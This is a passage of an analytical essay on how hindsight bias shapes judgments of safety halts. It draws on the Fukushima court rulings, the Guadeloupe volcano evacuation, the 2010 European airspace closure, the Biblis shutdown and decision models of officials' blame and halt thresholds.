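The 2002 assessment implied a probability of about 0.2% a year for the relevant earthquake off Fukushima, and not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant. Even someone who fully believed the assessment would have struggled to justify a halt on financial grounds. But 0.2% of 13.3 trillion yen is about 27 billion yen a year, which could have justified substantial spending on waterproofing. The calculation leaves out deaths and other harm to people from the evacuation, and including them would lower the threshold for a halt.

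Another weakness in the High Court's argument is that it rules out keeping the plant running while protection is built. At 0.2% a year, the risk is about 0.4% over two years of construction and about 4% over another 20 years without protection. An operator could reasonably accept the first risk but not the second. Under the court's reasoning, a worse possible accident requires a more drastic response, which perversely lets directors demand more evidence before they have to do anything.

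The court's point about engineering practice is more persuasive. Watertight rooms are the obvious remedy once everyone knows that water reached the power equipment, just as a proper test of the cut-off switch was after Buncefield. But people had considered waterproofing before the accident. Slides for a February 2008 meeting of TEPCO executives proposed studying better seals for doors and other openings, although for a tsunami of only about 7.7 metres.

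### Did the courts resist hindsight or excuse negligence?

The courts that cleared the executives seem to have resisted hindsight on the question of a halt, relying heavily on records from before the accident. The Cabinet Office had insisted on a warning about the limits of the 2002 assessment, and both the national disaster council and Fukushima prefecture had left the hypothetical earthquake out of their plans. In a 2008 survey, eight earthquake specialists gave an average weight of 39% to the view that an earthquake as powerful as that of 1896 could happen off Fukushima, 29% to the view that a weaker one could, and 33% to the view that such earthquakes would happen only where they had happened before. The High Court found no sign that any of the outside experts or other companies that TEPCO consulted had suggested a halt.

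Some of the other evidence is less reliable. The High Court gave weight to statements by TEPCO staff, academics and regulators that they had felt no urgency. They made these statements after the disaster, when some of them had reason to play down any earlier concern. The regulators had also not received the 15.7-metre figure until four days before the tsunami.

The court treated a TEPCO manager's statements inconsistently. He had told prosecutors that senior executives accepted a plan for tsunami protection in February 2008. The judges doubted this, partly because he was a suspect and might have wanted to reduce his own responsibility, but they accepted his statement that he had felt no urgency. The dispute over the plan matters because critics say that executives abandoned what they had agreed to. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an article by the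 anti-nuclear group CNIC, states that the executive committee had approved the measures, but the High Court found that it had not.

The Japan Atomic Power Company offers a better comparison, because its managers also had to decide without knowing the outcome. It ran the Tokai No. 2 plant, further down the coast, and had the same 2002 assessment. It went along with TEPCO's plan for further study, though someone at an internal meeting asked whether it was right to put the matter off. The company did not treat the assessment as a reason to halt its plant, but it did carry out tsunami protection work between December 2008 and September 2009. The High Court noted that the waterproofing was inadequate and that the company had not acted from a firm belief that such a tsunami was coming. Still, by this comparison, TEPCO's executives were not unusual in keeping their reactors running, but their failure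 to build even partial protection is harder to defend.

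## How are halts judged when no disaster follows?

When no disaster has followed a halt, official reviewers have mostly judged the decision by the evidence and procedures behind it, while the press and public have often judged it by the outcome. This pattern comes from only three well-known cases: the evacuation of a volcano's surroundings, the closure of European airspace and an order to shut a nuclear plant. No published experiment appears to have directly tested how people rate a shutdown order that turns out to have been needless.

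### What a reviewer can find out after a halt

Some halts remove a danger, while others only move people out of its way. Shutting down a reactor removes most of the danger, so nobody will ever learn whether it would have had an accident. Evacuating a town does not affect the volcano above it, so if the volcano stays quiet, everyone can see that the residents would have been safe at home. Halts of this second kind are therefore much easier to expose as false alarms. Some halts fall in between. When Californian power companies cut the supply in high winds, they can afterwards look for damaged lines that might have started a fire.

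When disasters are rare and very costly, even a sound policy of halting produces mostly false alarms. In the earlier example, closing the plant costs $10 million and an accident would cost $1 billion, so the Hand formula requires a halt when the probability of an accident is above 1%. Suppose the managers of 100 such plants each face a 2% probability, and all of them halt. They spend $1 billion in total and prevent, on average, two accidents that would have cost $2 billion. The other 98 halts prevent nothing, and nobody can tell which they are. A reviewer who approves only of halts that demonstrably prevented an accident would condemn nearly all of these managers, although each followed the formula.

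### The escalator's stop button

In September 1985, a department store clerk named Shirley Carroll fell and injured her knee when someone, never identified, pressed the emergency stop button on an escalator she was riding. She sued the manufacturer, Otis, and a psychologist testified that the button was bright red, uncovered and too easy for a small child to push. The jury awarded her about $42,900. An American appeal court upheld the award in *Shirley Carroll, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Otis Elevator Company, Defendant-appellant* (Eschbach, 1990), where it had to decide only whether the psychologist should have been allowed to testify. Eschbach's judgment states that a child pressed the button. Judge Frank Easterbrook agreed with the result, but in a separate opinion he blamed a prankster and said the clerk was only speculating that it was a child.

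Easterbrook's opinion is about the people an escalator's stop button protects, who were not in court. The button is there because moving steps can catch clothing or a finger. A trapped person is often a child and will probably panic, so the button has to be conspicuous, low and easy to press. Making it harder to find would spare some passengers a sudden stop but leave some trapped people with worse injuries. The engineers gave priority to trapped people because escalators move slowly and stops rarely cause falls. At a trial, however, a passenger injured by a stop "presents himself as a person, not a probability". The jury does not see the people whom an easily found button will protect, even if witnesses talk about them.

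The argument is persuasive as a description of the problem, but Easterbrook offers little evidence that the problem distorts verdicts. He concedes that juries mostly decide such cases sensibly. The main study he cites for bias found that juries treat rich defendants more harshly for the same type of injury, which is a different bias. His own footnote also makes the trade-off look less stark. From 1987, the American safety code required a transparent cover that a person could easily lift or push aside, with an alarm that sounded when it moved. Such a cover deters pranksters and hardly delays anyone in an emergency. But Otis had met the standards in force when it built the escalator, and Easterbrook thought courts might do better to treat this as conclusive than to rely on hindsight.

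Hastie and Viscusi quote the opinion at length in their railroad study and add that normally only cases with too few precautions and a harmful result go to trial. Their experiment has a similar gap, because no participant read about a case in which the order to stop the trains stayed in force, the company and its customers lost money for months, and nothing else happened.

### Non-events, near misses and elections

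Some of the experiments described earlier give indirect evidence. After President Nixon's trips in 1972, people who believed an event had not happened remembered giving it a lower probability than they had. Reviewers who know that no disaster came may likewise conclude that the danger was always slight. But good news seems to affect risk estimates less consistently than bad news. When Dutch doctors rated patients' care, knowing about a bad outcome raised their risk estimates in all three cases tabulated earlier, but knowing about a good outcome clearly lowered them in only one.

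In Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment, which is closer to a needless halt, people thought less of a decision to turn down a gamble when they learned that the gamble would have paid off. They knew for certain how the gamble would have turned out. A reviewer of an evacuation may also know what would have happened if people had stayed, but a reviewer of a plant closure usually doesn't know what would have happened if the plant had kept running.

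Earlier near misses can also count against a halt. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that people learn too little from near misses because managers count them as successes. Suppose a manager closes a plant because a pressure valve has stuck three times, though it freed itself each time. A reviewer who counts those three incidents as successes would treat them as evidence that the halt was unnecessary.

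Elections provide evidence from outside the laboratory, though it concerns spending rather than halts. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on natural disasters with county-level results in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and each additional vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

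Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The four-year estimate is imprecise, as their reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about $1.60 to $13. The spending would be worthwhile even at the lower end, but the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

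Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Public relief such as clearing debris earned no votes, even though anyone could see it. These results fit the idea that voters reward direct payments better than the idea that they ignore prevention because they can't see the damage it averted, which Healy and Malhotra list among several possible reasons. Direct payments for preparedness might have settled the matter, but the estimate of their effect was far too imprecise.

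Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, suspect that voters don't hear about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Participants also said how likely they would be to vote for a hypothetical governor who had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief. They read that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The researchers also found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums referred this way over a similar period.

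This is good evidence that people value prevention when they know about it. But the participants judged the governor without learning whether a disaster had followed, much as in the foresight condition. They might have been less generous to a governor who had raised taxes to guard against a flood if they knew that ten dry years had followed. Unlike a flood wall, a halt also often places a heavy burden on a few people, who lose their wages or have to leave their homes.

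### La Soufrière, 1976

La Soufrière is a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a detailed timeline of its last major crisis. Earthquakes became more frequent for a year, and on 8 July 1976 the volcano exploded without warning. About 25,000 people fled before anyone told them to, though nearly all had returned two weeks later. Scientists could not tell whether the explosion involved only steam and old rock or whether fresh magma was rising, which could have led to a far deadlier eruption. People in the region remembered the 1902 eruption of Montagne Pelée, which had destroyed a town on nearby Martinique.

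On 10 August, the volcanologist John Tomblin put the chance that magma was present at 25%, and the chance of a large eruption if it was present at 50%, which gives a 12.5% chance of both. Two days later, scientists reported that 40% of an ash sample was fresh volcanic glass, a sign of new magma near the surface. On 15 August, three scientists, including Tomblin, told officials that the process was irreversible. The prefect, who represented the French state on the island, then ordered 73,600 people to leave within a day.

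The feared eruption never came. La Soufrière produced 26 explosions by March 1977, all of steam and old material, and nobody died. The glass turned out to be from an eruption in about 1530. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, report that the evacuation lasted four to six months. It cost about $342 million at 1976 exchange rates, excluding uninsured property and livestock.

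An international committee of scientists reviewed the crisis in November 1976. It endorsed the August evacuation and, in the same report, recommended that people go home because the direct risk was now low. The committee thus separated what had been reasonable in August from what was known in November. The crisis was not yet over when the committee met, and the explosions resumed in January.

Three decades later, Hincks and colleagues reassessed the evidence from 1976. Seven volcanologists estimated how likely each warning sign would be if magma was rising and if it was not. A Bayesian belief network, a type of statistical model, then combined these estimates with the observations made at the time. The table compares the results with two estimates made during the crisis.

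| Date | Whose estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 1976 | Hincks and colleagues, in retrospect | About 30% chance of a magmatic eruption within three months (median) |
| 10 August 1976 | Tomblin, at the time | 12.5% chance of a large eruption |
| 16 August 1976 | The prefect, at the time | 1 in 10,000 chance that nothing would happen |
| 31 August 1976 | Hincks and colleagues, in retrospect | About 40% chance of a magmatic eruption within three months (mean) |

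Hincks and colleagues conclude that the decision to evacuate was rational and defensible, even though the most likely result in their model for 31 August was "no eruption", at about 50%. That was two weeks after the order, and the model's inputs for that date included the mistaken report of fresh glass. For 13 August, two days before the order, the model gave a slightly lower figure than for 9 July. The seven experts also knew how the crisis had ended and admitted that they could not fully recover the thinking of 1976. But because there was no eruption, hindsight bias would normally have lowered their estimates of the chance of one, so it is a poor explanation for figures this high. The researchers allow that some may be too high for other reasons.

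The evacuation can be defended even on Tomblin's much lower estimate. If a large eruption would have killed one in ten of the people who left, or about 7,400, then a 12.5% chance of one is an expected loss of about 920 lives. The evacuation therefore cost roughly $370,000 for each expected death avoided. The one-in-ten figure is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how a halt can be worth ordering even when it will probably be a false alarm.

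Keeping people away for months is harder to defend than evacuating them in August. By late September, American analysts had found no fresh glass in ash from the July explosion, and another laboratory had found no sign of new magmatic gas. Officials relaxed the restrictions in stages from early September but kept part of the evacuation in force until December. Much of the $342 million cost presumably came from these later months. Critics who use the full cost to condemn the original order are therefore also blaming it for later decisions. Residents contributed to the delay too, because many from the towns nearest the volcano were unwilling to return while ash was still falling.

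Public judgments have been harsher than the official ones. According to Komorowski and colleagues, some people on the island still regard the evacuation as unnecessary and think officials exaggerated the risk for political reasons. Economic resentment contributed, because the crisis hastened the banana port's move out of the evacuated capital, Basse-Terre. *Disaster Prediction and Political Decision* (1976) describes heavy losses to farming and tourism, looting, and a political fight between the prefect and his opponents. It states that the volcano "did not explode", although it exploded 17 times that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcanoes* recounts that the most alarmed scientists prevailed, then notes that the big eruption had still not come 20 years later. That has almost no bearing on whether the order was right, because the decision concerned the next few weeks or months.

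Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Paris institute responsible for La Soufrière, repeatedly played down the danger. His forecast came closest to the result, but the institute's scientific board dismissed him as head of the observatories in October 1976. The accuracy of his forecast is weak evidence that he understood the volcano better than his colleagues. If the chance of a magmatic eruption was 40%, anyone who confidently predicted none had a 60% chance of being right by luck. Hincks and colleagues think that the evidence did not justify the very definite views on either side.

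### The ash cloud of 2010

In April 2010, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent unusually fine ash towards Europe, and authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace for about six days. Under international guidance, pilots were to avoid ash altogether. The authorities had good reason to be cautious, because in 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet had flown through ash over Indonesia and lost power in all four engines before the crew managed to restart them. But regulators and engine makers had never agreed how much ash an engine could safely take in. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights, and their trade association, IATA, estimated the lost revenue at $1.7 billion.

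Several airlines ran test flights during the closure, found no damage and complained that the authorities had overreacted. But the flights were too few to rule out a serious risk. If the ash had disabled an aircraft on one flight in 100, 40 test flights would still have had a two-in-three chance of passing without incident. Europe has more than 20,000 flights on a normal day, so the same risk would have disabled about 200 aircraft a day. On 20 April, after consulting the manufacturers, the British regulator began to allow flights through low concentrations of ash, up to 2 milligrams per cubic metre.

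The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examined the episode in a 2011 report on scientific advice in emergencies. It criticized the preparations most, and worried that the government sought scientific advice once an emergency had begun instead of using it to plan. This is a fair criticism of how the government gathered information. Officials may be acting reasonably when they close airspace because nobody has established a safe limit, even if the system they work in should have established one years earlier.

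Later analysis of the ash gave the closure some support. Gislason and colleagues reported in 2011 that particles from the first explosive phase were especially sharp and abrasive, and therefore hazardous to aircraft. Nobody had this result on 15 April, so it cannot show that the decision was sound when officials made it. It also doesn't settle whether the closure was too broad, because the danger to an engine also depends on the concentration of ash along its route. A reviewer who praises the closure because the ash proved abrasive is judging by the result, as the airlines did when their test aircraft landed safely.

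### Biblis, 2011

A week after the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, the German state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to keep both reactors at its Biblis nuclear plant shut for three months. One was already down for maintenance. The order was part of a moratorium on Germany's oldest reactors, agreed between the federal government and the states concerned. The authorities had found no new defect at Biblis, but they argued that the accident in Japan had cast doubt on earlier safety assumptions and that the plants should stand idle during a review.

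RWE obeyed the order and challenged it in court. In February 2013, the state's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful because the environment ministry had not given RWE a hearing first and the legal conditions for a shutdown were not met. In December, the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow a further appeal. RWE then claimed about €235 million in damages from Hesse and the federal government, and the state parliament set up a committee of inquiry into how the flawed order had come about and who was responsible.

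These proceedings concerned the grounds for the order and how the ministry issued it. The absence of an accident rightly played no part. Even if Biblis had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, which would be alarmingly high for a nuclear plant, the chance over three months would have been 1 in 4,000. Three months without an accident were therefore very likely whether the plant was acceptably safe or far too dangerous to run.

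The Hesse court's ruling on Biblis resembles the judgments that cleared TEPCO's executives, although no disaster occurred at Biblis. The Tokyo High Court decided that a disputed earthquake assessment was too weak a basis for a duty to halt a plant. The Hesse court decided that a distant disaster did not give the authorities the power to halt Biblis without evidence of a specific danger there. The legal questions differed, but judges in both countries wanted firm evidence about the particular plant before accepting that a shutdown was required or allowed.

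## Does expecting a biased review make a halt more or less attractive?

An official who wants to protect herself will find a halt more attractive if she expects a biased review to add mainly to the blame for disasters. If she expects it to increase the blame for disasters and for unnecessary halts by the same proportion, her decision will not change. If she expects a larger proportional increase for unnecessary halts, she will wait longer before halting. Published models of biased review also reach different conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about what reviewers can see and what the official stands to lose.

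### An official who cares only about blame

Suppose an official can halt a plant or let it run, and a halt removes the danger completely. If the plant runs, disaster strikes with probability p. After a disaster, a reviewer finds her at fault with probability f_D, and she suffers a loss K_D in money, reputation or employment. If she halts the plant, a reviewer finds her at fault with probability f_H, and she loses K_H. Nobody blames her if the plant runs and nothing happens.

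Running the plant therefore costs her p × f_D × K_D on average, and halting it costs her f_H × K_H. She halts when

p > (f_H × K_H) / (f_D × K_D)

The right-hand side is her halt threshold. Suppose K_D is 10 units and her expected blame for a halt is 0.3 units, perhaps because she has a 10% chance of losing 3. The illustrative values for f_D are 33% and 67%, the shares of laypeople who decided against the railroad before and after the accident. At 33%, her threshold is 0.3 / 3.3, or 9.1%. At 67%, it falls to 4.5%, so the harsher review makes her halt at about half the risk. But if hindsight also doubles her expected blame for a halt, from 0.3 to 0.6, the threshold returns to about 9%.

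This model keeps f_D the same at every level of risk, but real reviewers probably find fault more often when the danger was greater. Letting f_D rise with risk would change the numbers but not the direction of the effect, as long as biased reviewers blame her more than fair ones would at every level of risk.

### Comparing her threshold with the social one

By the Hand formula, the social threshold for a halt is its cost divided by the harm it prevents. For the earlier plant, where closing costs $10 million and an accident would cost $1 billion, that is 1%. An official with a threshold of 9.1% would keep the plant running at a 5% risk, far above the social threshold. A biased review that lowers her threshold to 4.5% is an improvement, although she is still too reluctant to halt. Even if reviewers blamed her after every disaster, her threshold would still be 3%.

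If closing the plant cost $90 million instead, the social threshold would be 9%. The more lenient reviewers would then give her almost the right incentive, while the harsher ones would lead her to halt at a 5% risk, when halting costs more than the expected loss it prevents. Both comparisons assume that the true risk is known. Peters notes that if hindsight estimates are more accurate than foresight estimates, judging people by them would deter more efficiently.

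The two thresholds can differ greatly when the possible disaster is very large. If an accident at the first plant would cost $100 billion, the social threshold falls to 0.01%. The official's own threshold hardly changes, because her loss is still limited to her job.

### What else moves the threshold

The table starts from the harsher review, in which f_D is 67%, and changes one thing at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

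| Situation | Halt threshold |
|---|---|
| Halting costs the official 0.3 in expected blame | 4.5% |
| Reviewers rarely examine halts, so the expected blame is 0.1 | 1.5% |
| The halt may visibly hurt people, so the expected blame is 1.5 | 22% |
| She has an even chance of leaving office before a disaster, and then escapes blame | 9.0% |
| The halt removes only half the danger, and reviewers blame her equally for any disaster | 9.0% |

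If nobody ever reviewed halts, and they had no other drawbacks for her, she would order one at the slightest danger. In practice, she may also lose a bonus or the goodwill of her colleagues if she orders a halt, whether or not anybody reviews it. Losses like these raise the level of danger at which she would halt, and hindsight does not change them.

Some halts have identifiable victims, like the store clerk who fell when someone stopped the escalator. When both choices can produce victims, the biases largely cancel out. Suppose a halt has a 40% chance of hurting someone, and that reviewers then blame the official 30% of the time, which she counts as a loss of 10 units. This adds 1.2 units to her expected loss from halting and raises her threshold for halting to 22%. If hindsight doubles that 30% to 60%, the threshold rises to 40%, close to the 45% it would have been with neither bias.

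A short term of office discourages halts because the drawbacks of a halt are immediate, while a danger may last for years. In the table, an even chance of leaving office first cancels the whole effect of doubling f_D. Leaving office protects an official more from dismissal than from legal action, which can come long after the decision, as it did for TEPCO's executives.

After some disasters, reviewers blame everyone in charge, including people who ordered a halt that came too late or covered too little. This harshness gives an official less reason to order a halt, because halting then helps her only by making a disaster less likely. If reviewers gave her some credit for halting and blamed her only 20% of the time when disaster struck anyway, her threshold in the last row would be 5.3% instead of 9.0%.

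### Companies that pay for the damage

A company that has to compensate victims faces a different calculation, because its penalty depends on the harm. Legal scholars have mostly worried that biased verdicts would make defendants too careful. Peters shares this concern but adds, citing Rachlinski's *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998), that whether the bias causes wasteful behaviour depends on how strong it is, what the excess precautions cost and how much they reduce the risk. If the bias is extreme, defendants will take the socially best level of care and accept liability when accidents happen, much as they would under strict liability, where defendants pay even when they are not at fault.

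In this invented example, an accident would do $100 million of damage, and the company can buy no safety programmes, one or two. The last three columns of the table give its average total cost, in millions of dollars, under three kinds of review. A fair court finds negligence only if the company bought no programme. A biased court finds negligence unless it bought both. An extremely biased court finds negligence after every accident.

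| | Cost of precautions | Chance of an accident | Fair court | Biased court | Extremely biased court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 5% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One programme | 1 | 2% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both programmes | 2.5 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

One programme is best for society. It costs $1 million and leaves an expected loss of $2 million, while the second costs $1.5 million and prevents only $1 million of expected damage. The company buys one programme under the fair court and both under the biased court. Under the extremely biased court, buying the second no longer protects the company from liability, so it buys only one.

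A precaution that removes the danger completely works differently. In Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment, hiring an operator was worth the cost if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. If the city expected a 57.7% chance of being held liable after a flood, as in the hindsight group, hiring the operator would save it money only if the yearly chance of a flood were above 17.3%. If liability were certain, that threshold would fall to 10%, but no lower. A defendant who pays only for the damage therefore has no financial reason to order a complete halt too early, however biased the court. That incentive would require a further penalty, such as punitive damages, prosecution or the end of someone's career.

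### Reviewers who overestimate what others knew

Madarász (2008), in *Information Projection*, modelled hindsight bias as a mistake about who knew what. A person who has a piece of information exaggerates the chance that others had it too. If the true chance is q, the biased person believes it is

(1 − ρ) × q + ρ

where ρ measures the bias, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Suppose a manager had a 10% chance of knowing about a crack. A reviewer who knows about the crack, and whose ρ is 0.5, puts that chance at 55%.

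In the model's main application, an expert of unknown skill, who cares about his reputation, makes a recommendation from limited evidence. An evaluator then learns whether the recommendation succeeded, along with new facts about the case, and judges the expert's skill as if he had had those facts from the start. Madarász proves that the evaluator underestimates experts on average, and by more when the later facts are more useful. A more thorough investigation therefore lowers the average expert's reputation further.

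For example, suppose half of all experts are skilled. On the early evidence, skilled experts succeed 60% of the time and the others 30%. With the later facts, skilled experts would have succeeded 90% of the time and the others 45%, and a fully biased evaluator expects these higher rates. After a failure, a fair evaluator puts the chance that the expert is skilled at 36%, but the biased one puts it at 15%. After a success, both put it at 67%. Averaged over all cases, the fair evaluator's estimate is 50%, the true share of skilled experts, and the biased one's is 38%.

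Fear of such a review does not change what the expert recommends on the evidence he already has. He still chooses the option most likely to succeed, because success always leaves him with a better reputation than failure. This result is hard to apply to shutdown decisions. If success means that no disaster occurs, the expert should always recommend a halt. If an unnecessary halt counts as a failure, evaluators need to be able to recognise one, and they usually can't once a plant has closed.

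### Why an official may avoid a warning

In Madarász's model, the expert protects his reputation by changing which information he collects. The model treats two pieces of information as substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, like a street address and a full postcode, and as complements if having one makes the other more useful, like latitude and longitude.

An expert who fears a biased review will order too many tests that duplicate what the evaluator will learn later, because these tests narrow the gap between what the expert knew and what the evaluator will know. Engineers might delay a project to gather such information even if it is not worth the delay. The expert will also avoid information that becomes clear only when combined with the outcome. In Madarász's example, a social worker could make a useful but ambiguous phone call to a foster family. Evaluators will eventually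 learn whether the child was injured, and an injury combined with the call may confirm abuse, so the social worker will have a better reputation on average if she never calls. For the same reason, Madarász expects engineers to be reluctant to record ambiguous forecasts of catastrophe.

The threshold model gives a similar result. Suppose the official believes her plant has a 4% chance of disaster, and she can order a free study. Half the time, the study will lower her estimate to 2%. The other half, it will produce an unclear warning that raises her estimate to 6%. If a disaster happened, reviewers would blame her 33% of the time with no warning on file, but 67% of the time with one, because they would read it as decisive.

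- Without the study, she runs the plant at an expected cost to herself of 4% × 3.3, or 0.13.
- With a reassuring study, she runs it at a cost of 2% × 3.3, or 0.07.
- With a warning, running the plant would cost her 6% × 6.7, or 0.40, so she halts at a cost of 0.30.

Her expected loss is about 0.18 if she orders the study and 0.13 if she doesn't, so she refuses it even though it is free. She would refuse it even if a reassuring report protected her from all blame, because her expected loss with the study would still be 0.15. Her refusal leaves the public worse off. If a disaster does 100 units of harm to society and a halt does 5, the expected harm is 4 units without the study and 3.5 with it.

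Some of this temptation would exist without any bias. With those costs, the social threshold is 5%, so even a fair reviewer would blame an official who ran the plant at a 6% risk after a warning. Hindsight bias adds to the temptation because even weak warnings can later be held against an official who received them, including warnings that a sensible official could have set aside. At TEPCO, the calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami became central evidence against the executives, although it relied on a disputed assessment.

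The official will want the study if reviewers also blame people for failing to ask. If having no study on file raised f_D from 33% to 50%, her loss from not having the study would be 0.20, and she would order it. Her choice therefore depends largely on whether a reviewer can discover that a study was possible. Madarász also considers an expert who can run a test without the evaluator finding out. This expert runs too many tests of both kinds, because he benefits from the information while the evaluator thinks he solved a harder problem. In an organisation, this might lead managers to prefer private calculations and spoken briefings to written reports.

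Fear of being judged in hindsight may discourage safety measures as well as studies. Sanchirico cites an argument by the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar that this fear keeps manufacturers from adopting new precautions, whereas the usual worry is that it makes them too careful. Manufacturers may hold back because a new safeguard, like a written warning, can later serve as evidence that they knew about the danger.

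Ordinary incentives don't solve the problem in Madarász's model. A bonus for success may change how much information experts collect, but they still gain by favouring the wrong kind. Raising every expert's rating to compensate for the bias doesn't help either, and more frequent reviews make the distortion worse. Reviewing successes more often than failures does help, under certain conditions. In the numerical example above, the biased evaluator was wrong only after failures, so a promotion committee that studied only successes in detail, and merely counted the failures, would judge experts correctly. This could work for routine decisions, but no government could decline to investigate a major disaster.

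### Officials who want to keep their jobs

An official may neglect a rare danger even if the people who judge her are rational. Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, modelled a policymaker who can either prepare for a crisis or work on things that benefit the public if no crisis comes. The public can't see the policymaker's ability or her choice, and decides whether to keep her based on the result. If the crisis is rare enough, she does not prepare for it, even when it could be catastrophic and the public would want her to prepare.

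Suppose preparation raises the chance of re-election by 60 percentage points if a crisis comes, and other work raises it by 4 points if no crisis comes. A policymaker who wants re-election will prepare only if the chance of a crisis is above 4/64, or about 6%. As in the threshold model, this figure does not depend on the size of the disaster.

The model fits routine maintenance better than a shutdown, because the public can usually see a halt. But *The wrong kind of transparency* (Prat, 2002) finds that information about an expert's action itself, as distinct from its consequences, can do harm by encouraging conformism. Where most plants keep running through most warnings, an official who orders a halt may seem to have poor judgment, and she will not be vindicated if nobody can tell afterwards whether the danger was real. After a notorious disaster, halting might become the conventional choice,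 and the same pressure would then produce too many halts.

Letting reviewers see the consequences does not necessarily improve decisions either. Earlier models had suggested that an expert who wants to look competent could decide better, but not worse, if his employer will learn how things turned out. *Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that this depends on the costs of different mistakes. An expert whose employer will see the consequences can become more likely to choose the action that will probably prove correct, which is a bad rule when one mistake is much worse than the other. With a 2% chance of an eruption, "no eruption" is very likely to be right, yet an evacuation may still be worth ordering. An official who mainly wants to be proved right would not evacuate until the chance exceeded 50%.

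The possibility of a later halt can also encourage people to start risky projects. In *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011), an expert recommends a reform, and the principal may cancel it if bad news arrives. After a cancellation, nobody can verify whether the reform would have worked. Liu and Sanyal find that the possibility of cancellation leads less well-informed experts to recommend the reform more often, presumably because a cancellation hides their mistakes. An adviser who approves a doubtful plant may similarly count on someone else to close it before its faults become obvious.

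*Hindsight biased evaluation of political decision makers* (2011) adds a biased judge to this kind of career model by assuming that voters can't recall what they knew before the outcome. In this model, able politicians have better private information than the public. Less able ones sometimes imitate them by going against the public evidence, even when the policy they choose is likely to do harm. Hindsight bias can reduce these gambles and leave society better off. A plausible reason is that voters who think the result was always obvious give little credit to a politician who defied the evidence and was right. The bias would then discourage both halting on weak evidence and refusing to halt on strong evidence.

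*Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government* (2024) reports on a survey of Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic. At the peak of the first wave, the average respondent wrongly remembered having supported significantly stricter restrictions at its start than they actually had. A randomised experiment that varied the strength of this bias found that it reduced trust in government. A leader who restricted too little would therefore face voters who believed they had wanted to act sooner. If the wave had never come, the same kind of error might have led voters to remember opposing restrictions that they had actually supported.

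## Do people who expect blame choose differently?

People who expect to answer for a decision often choose differently. They tend to move towards the option they can most easily defend, which may be a precaution or leaving things alone, so they do not reliably become more cautious. There is much less evidence on whether fear of a biased review changes what officials do.

### What the public would blame officials for

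An official who wants to avoid blame has to predict what people will blame her for. *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) studied this using terrorist attacks. The researchers first asked 60 students how the US Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Of these, 55% wanted it to balance the likelihood of each attack against its consequences, 27% wanted it to concentrate on the likeliest attacks, 17% on the most severe, and only 1% on those for which the public would blame it most.

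Another 111 students rated how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent attacks on famous buildings, bridges and stations. At the end of the hour-long session, after unrelated questionnaires, they rated how likely terrorists were to attempt each attack.

| Means of attack | Blame (0 to 6) | Likelihood (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked airliner | 3.50 | 3.69 |
| Rocket launcher | 3.04 | 3.35 |
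| Truck bomb | 2.90 | 4.70 |

The students thought a truck bomb was the most likely attack but would blame the government most for a hijacked airliner. For each means of attack, those who thought it likely assigned hardly any more blame than those who thought it unlikely (r = 0.06 to 0.09). With a sample of 111, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.27, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. The number of deaths, about 50 or about 300, also made no difference, much as the size of the loss had made no difference to laypeople in the railroad case.

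People may have a good reason to blame the government more for a hijacking. Every airline passenger goes through a security check, while no one inspects every truck, so a hijacking suggests that somebody failed at a specific job. In a later experiment, McGraw and colleagues found no link between blame and how easy an attack would be to prevent. But that experiment did not include a hijacked airliner, and participants rated all 12 attacks as about equally easy to prevent, so it could not have revealed much of a link.

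That later experiment also tested whether officials could reduce blame by pointing out that an attack had been unlikely. Its 180 adult participants were split into ten groups of about 18. Some groups saw a ranking of the 12 attacks by likelihood, which was presented as the work of experts but was based on the answers of 20 ordinary people. Among participants who set budget priorities, the correlation between an attack's likelihood and its priority was about zero without the ranking and 0.67 with it. Among those who assigned blame, the correlation between likelihood and blame was about zero with or without the ranking.

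McGraw and colleagues conclude that citing the odds can justify a budget beforehand but will not protect an official from blame after an attack. The data support this only weakly. The groups were so small that even the effect on budgets was barely significant, and a moderate effect on blame could have gone unnoticed. Participants also saw only the order of the attacks, without numerical probabilities such as one in 10,000.

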